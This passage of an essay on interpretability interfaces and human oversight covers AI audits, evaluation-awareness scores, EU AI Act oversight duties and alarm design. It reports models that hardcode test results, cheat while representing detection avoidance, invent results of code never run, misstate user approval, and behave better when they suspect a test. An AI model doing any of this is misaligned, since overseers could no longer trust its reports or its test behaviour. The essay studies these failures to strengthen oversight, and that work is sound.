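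An interface can deal with part of this. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered out incoherent groups of features before showing the rest to the agent. A designer could also show the same readings for the original Llama model beside those for the target, so that the auditor can discount whatever appears in both. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent that compared activations before and after extra training identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents limited to prompting. But no display can fix a method that produces false confessions, so the designer would do better to leave that method out, or at least to show how often it produces confessions from a model with nothing to confess.

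The last cause is that the right hypothesis is hard to form. One model faked solutions by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. An interface could help a little by suggesting a specific task that would activate such a feature.

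In another case, better presentation probably wouldn't have helped. Petri's summaries described in plain words how a model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents misclassified this as sycophancy. This is a limit of the auditor, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025, so a stronger agent might already get more out of the same tools, but it might also get more out of chat.

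### What internals have added to release decisions

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one case, Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the NLA's descriptions referred to avoiding detection. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before it released the model internally for agentic work. The team responsible included interpretability researchers. This is the clearest case of such researchers having a formal role in a deployment decision, although the deployment was internal.

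The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the procedure more fully. Behavioural monitoring had flagged some transcripts as concerning. An investigator agent with an NLA searched them for places where the internals differed from what the model wrote or did. Claude sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the results. The patterns included leaving out a caveat that the internals marked as important, representing the user as having approved an action when they hadn't, and reasoning at length about a harmful action after apparently settling on it.

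In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its test runs, but it could not run code in that session. The NLA's descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". Anyone who checked the available tools could have seen that the claim was false. The NLA adds evidence that the model represented the claim as invented, which would make it a fabrication rather than a mistake. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the NLA might have inferred this from the context.

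In the other example, the model advised a dependent user well over many simulated months, regularly encouraging the user to turn to other people and a therapist. The descriptions repeatedly referred to scoring and evaluation, though nobody had mentioned either. Much later, the model's written reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test, which partly corroborated the descriptions.

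Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of anything the NLA found. The procedure covered only transcripts that already looked suspicious, so it was better suited to explaining bad behaviour than to finding a model that behaves well for bad reasons. The activations came from an early version of the model, and the card doesn't report how common each pattern was.

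Anthropic then turned this kind of reading into a score. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the next model on November 9, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the model's system card reports the results. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of being tested to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

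cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is a strong one. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of the transcripts where it treats the situation as a test and in 5% of the others (invented numbers). The audit would then find misbehaviour in about 3.3% of transcripts, while the rate in real use might be 5%. If awareness makes no difference, the audit's figure needs no correction. The 43% alone doesn't tell a reader which of these situations applies.

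An outside test, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gives a rough estimate of the effect without using internals. peralice gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. Telling a model that it is in a test may also affect it differently from what it infers by itself. But the experiment measures a change in behaviour, which cheema found missing from the card. Researchers could combine it with the internal score by checking whether cheating falls most in the runs where that score is high.

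It is hard to tell how much the internal readings influenced the decision to release the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. Mowshowitz also thinks the company's assessments of whether a new model crosses a risk threshold usually turn out well, but describes them as "a function of vibes", made after gathering a lot of data. The white-box analysis of Mythos 5.1 fits that description, because it doesn't specify what finding would have counted as a significant concern.

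## Making the interface part of human oversight

An audit before release leads to a decision about one version of a model. Human oversight continues while the model is in use, and the overseer is often an operator with a few minutes for each case. An interface to the model's internals can help that operator only if several conditions are met.

### Four conditions

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete a company's customer records without permission, and a panel that reads the agent's activations is meant to warn an operator. The panel can prevent the deletion only if it reads the activations faithfully, the warning arrives in time, and the operator understands it and has the authority and means to stop the agent.

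Any one of these can fail even when the others don't. The panel could indicate that the user approved the deletion when the model represents no such approval. The operator could take a correct warning about "unauthorised access" to mean that somebody mistyped a password. The warning could arrive in a report the next morning, after the records are gone. Or the operator could understand it immediately but have only a thumbs-down button to respond with. In each case someone might still save the records, but not because of the interface.

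The chance that the panel prevents the deletion is therefore a product:

P(prevented) = P(faithful) × P(understood) × P(in time) × P(able to act)

Each probability here assumes that the conditions before it hold. If all four are 0.9, the product is about 0.66. A perfectly faithful display would raise it only to 0.73. If the operator can't stop the agent, the product is zero however good the display is.

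This list may still be incomplete. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work arguing that overseers must also stay attentive and have a reason to do the task well. Without such conditions, people may routinely approve everything and still take the blame for outcomes they could not influence.

How much time an overseer has depends on the type of oversight. Faas and colleagues distinguish watching a system live, reviewing its logs afterwards, and setting limits on it in advance. Weekly log reviews may be enough to correct a chatbot that explains things badly, but they can't prevent a deletion.

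### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the help of "appropriate human-machine interface tools" (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended). *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists unsuitable interfaces among the risks that the article implies.

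The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. None of it seems to require access to a model's internals:

| Overseers must be able to | How a provider could support this without internals | What internals could add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Test results, logs and error reports | Warnings about problems that the output hides |
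| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | Training, and practice on cases with known errors | Little, and a convincing panel could make the bias worse |
| Interpret the output correctly | Documentation and confidence scores | Evidence about how the model reached the output |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Ordinary controls | A reason to use them |
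| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | A stop button | Steering, though its side effects make it a poor substitute for stopping |

The article comes closest to addressing internals where it requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 13* similarly requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the instructions must include, where applicable, the system's characteristics relevant to explaining its output. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the Act as mandating explainability for high-risk systems. That is a reasonable summary if it means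 explaining outputs, but it does not imply a duty to show anyone the activations.

Article 14 also does not explicitly require an interpretation tool to be faithful. The compliance questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) go further and include whether the instructions describe measures to verify the faithfulness and robustness of interpretability techniques. A provider that adds a panel showing a model's internals should be able to answer this question, because a misleading panel could leave overseers worse off than no panel.

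The Act's provision on automation bias is also fairly weak. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out, the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. But people can know about a bias and still have it, so a warning on the screen is poor evidence that they resist it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

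Deployers are partly responsible for giving overseers the authority and means they need. Under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore addresses every condition in the example to some extent, though it mostly only implies that the display must be faithful.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates.

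A hiring tool already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

It also remains unclear what the duties mean in practice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and leave guidance on meeting the requirements for later. European standards will help providers demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN published a draft of the standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment until October. The draft has sections on reaction time, overload, interventions triggered by alerts, and testing for automation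 bias. Testing for this bias would be a clear improvement on only making people aware of it.

### An alarm that is nearly always wrong

An operator can't read the internals of every conversation, so a likely design is an alarm that picks out the suspicious ones. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, and that an alarm based on activations detects 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (these numbers are invented). In a million sessions, there are 100 harmful ones, of which the alarm catches 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

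90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%, or about 1 in 112

At five minutes per alarm, an operator would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to review them all. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.1% of the time, so operators may learn to ignore the alarms.

The most obvious improvement, catching more of the harmful sessions, barely changes this:

| Design | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Harmful sessions missed |
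|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 | 10 |
| Detects every harmful session | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 | 0 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 10 |
| Original alarm, then a second check of each flagged session | 81 | 100 | 1 in 2.2 | 19 |

The last row assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Two probes on the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so it would be better to pair the internal alarm with a different kind of check, such as one on the actions the agent took. The second check also nearly doubles the number of harmful sessions that nobody sees, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm.

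Developers should therefore report the false alarm rate at realistic frequencies of harm. Overall accuracy is useless here, because an alarm that never goes off would classify 99.99% of sessions correctly, compared with 99.0% for the original alarm.

The response to an alarm should also depend on how reliable the alarm is. Automatically ending every flagged session would cut off 9,999 harmless sessions to stop 90 harmful ones. Pausing an agent before an irreversible step and asking for confirmation would disrupt the harmless sessions much less. The interface could group similar alarms for the operator and list those with the worst possible consequences first.

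Missed cases are harder to deal with. There are only 10 among the 989,911 sessions that the alarm doesn't flag, so a random sample of 10,000 of these has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. The operator's company therefore learns little about what the alarm misses from a sample with no harmful sessions. To measure this, it has to plant harmful sessions, which it can also use to test the operator. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors to test operators, and suggests that those who miss them could be given a break, a change of task or more training.

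### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

Even with a better alarm, someone still has to review conversations week after week. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months while they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. The tutors read anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on at least five a week. They saw only text, so the study is evidence about oversight work in general, not about displays of internals.

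At a workshop after six weeks, the tutors described the task as boring and tiring, and seven of the eight questioned whether their feedback had any effect. The feedback changed the assistant only once, in week 9, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before letting it affect students. The researchers used it to rewrite the assistant's instructions, mainly asking for shorter explanations and hints that gave less away.

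The researchers also added five features to the interface at that point, which let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, send messages to students, and receive comments on their own feedback. Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them what one called "a sense of community". Ratings of mastery, which covers how well people understand their task and its effects, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth.

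Although the tutors liked sharing conversations, all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable afterwards. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature made the tutors notice how little contact the work involved. This is plausible, but the changes were all introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. The study also didn't measure whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes, so the more pleasant interface may not have made oversight more effective.

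At the end, all eight tutors were still concerned about the impact of their feedback. Better design could not solve this problem, because an interface can show people what their interventions changed but can't help if the organisation rarely acts on them.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for good behaviour. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and judged it the opposite way in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements and help people discuss them, but somebody still has to decide what the assistant ought to do. The same applies to more technical oversight, such as Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1, where a clearer display would not have settled what should count as a significant concern.

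The study raises a privacy problem too, because overseeing a chatbot means reading what people write to it. Displaying internals could make this worse by also revealing what the model has inferred about users, such as an illness they never mentioned.

### Whether overseeing AI makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue, more pessimistically, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators with less practice and less awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared for the rare cases when they have to take over. AI agents add a stream of approval requests, and people who approve hundreds of routine steps stop checking them closely.

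This could also affect the agents. If tired users approve plans that merely sound confident, and developers treat approval as success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve, even if nobody intends it to.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records are necessary, but doubt that they are sufficient. People have to think carefully to use an explanation, and heavy use of AI may erode their ability to do so. Explanations can also be wrong, or lead a person to settle on a judgement too early. No interface can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. The operator of the customer database could easily get into the habit of clicking past an attribution graph shown beside each request.

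Their position paper reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence it cites concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, such as essay writers whose brain activity showed less connectivity. This is weaker evidence about someone whose only job is to review an AI system. But programmers who work with agents are usually both users and overseers. The paper cites interviews and self-reports in which they describe losing touch with the code they have to check.

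People might also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that users evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving faster than research on their cognitive effects. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, though they don't show that it will fail.

The proposed remedies seem sensible even if the effect is smaller than feared. An interface could have operators record their own judgement before it shows the AI's recommendation. It could also group related actions into batches and require explicit verification before consequential steps. The employer could enforce breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

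A panel of internals could follow the same rule and stay hidden until the operator has formed a view. This would reduce the panel's influence on that view and give the company a record of how often the panel changed people's minds and whether the change was for the better. It would slow every review, so it probably makes sense only for serious cases. Companies could also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

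### AI systems that read internals for people

Since people can read so little of a model's internals, developers have started using AI systems to read them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model under study actively help a person understand it over several turns of conversation. The model would use its estimate of what the person knows, as a teacher does when noticing where a student is confused.

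This addresses a weakness of fixed displays, which give a philosophy student and a researcher the same grid, but it depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and think methods that inspect the internals directly are better suited to high-stakes cases where a model might be deceptive.

They do suggest one way to use conversation in such cases, which they compare to surgery on an awake patient. A researcher changes part of the model's internals and asks the model to explain the result. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researcher can see independently. This is still a proposal, and it protects against deception only as far as that evidence is reliable. A model could also give an honest but mistaken explanation.

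*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also objects that the explanation depends on the path of the conversation, so another person may not be able to reproduce it. Kim and colleagues suggest ending the conversation with a written summary that others can check. That helps with record-keeping, but the model being explained would write the summary.

Using a separate AI system as the reader removes that conflict, but someone still has to check the reader. In Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.1, anything the investigator agent overlooked would probably not have reached the human reviewers, however carefully they read the final report.

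A second AI reader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two readers that each miss 10% of problems will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same problems. Two copies of one model, or two models that rely on the same natural language autoencoder, may miss nearly the same problems.

The checking has to end with something people can verify without trusting another reader. They can plant problems and count how many appear in the final report, inspect a random sample of what the reader discarded, and change the activations behind an important claim to see whether the behaviour changes. Each claim in the report should link to the raw readings so that people can run these checks. A reader that finds planted problems may still miss a fault that arose in another way, as the uneven results across *AuditBench*'s targets suggest.

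### Who can see inside closed models

All of this assumes that the overseer, or someone the overseer trusts, can obtain the activations. Anyone with suitable hardware can compute them for an open-weight model, but normally only the developer can do so for a closed one. Customers using a closed model through the developer's service receive its outputs and whatever else the developer chooses to provide. This is why Karvonen and Marks could measure hiring gaps in GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet but could apply their internal correction only to open models.

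A company that builds a hiring tool on a closed model is in the same position. It can give its overseers logs, tests and a stop button, but it needs the developer's help to add a panel showing the model's internals. If the developer supplies one, the overseers can check whether it is faithful only by comparing its readings with the model's behaviour.

Regulators may be able to get more access. The European Union's amendments of July 2026 allow the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to order operators under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. The office can appoint independent experts and auditors to help, and operators that refuse can face fines. The provision doesn't specify whether access includes weights and activations. An auditor who could only send prompts couldn't use most of the tools researchers have built.

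Instead of handing over the weights, a developer could run test cases chosen by an outside auditor, including some with planted faults, and return the readings. This would reveal less, but the auditor would still need assurance that the developer had run the same model that customers use and had not altered the results.

Regulators would most like to know that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Supporting that claim credibly is a harder problem than getting full access to the model, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes it as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.
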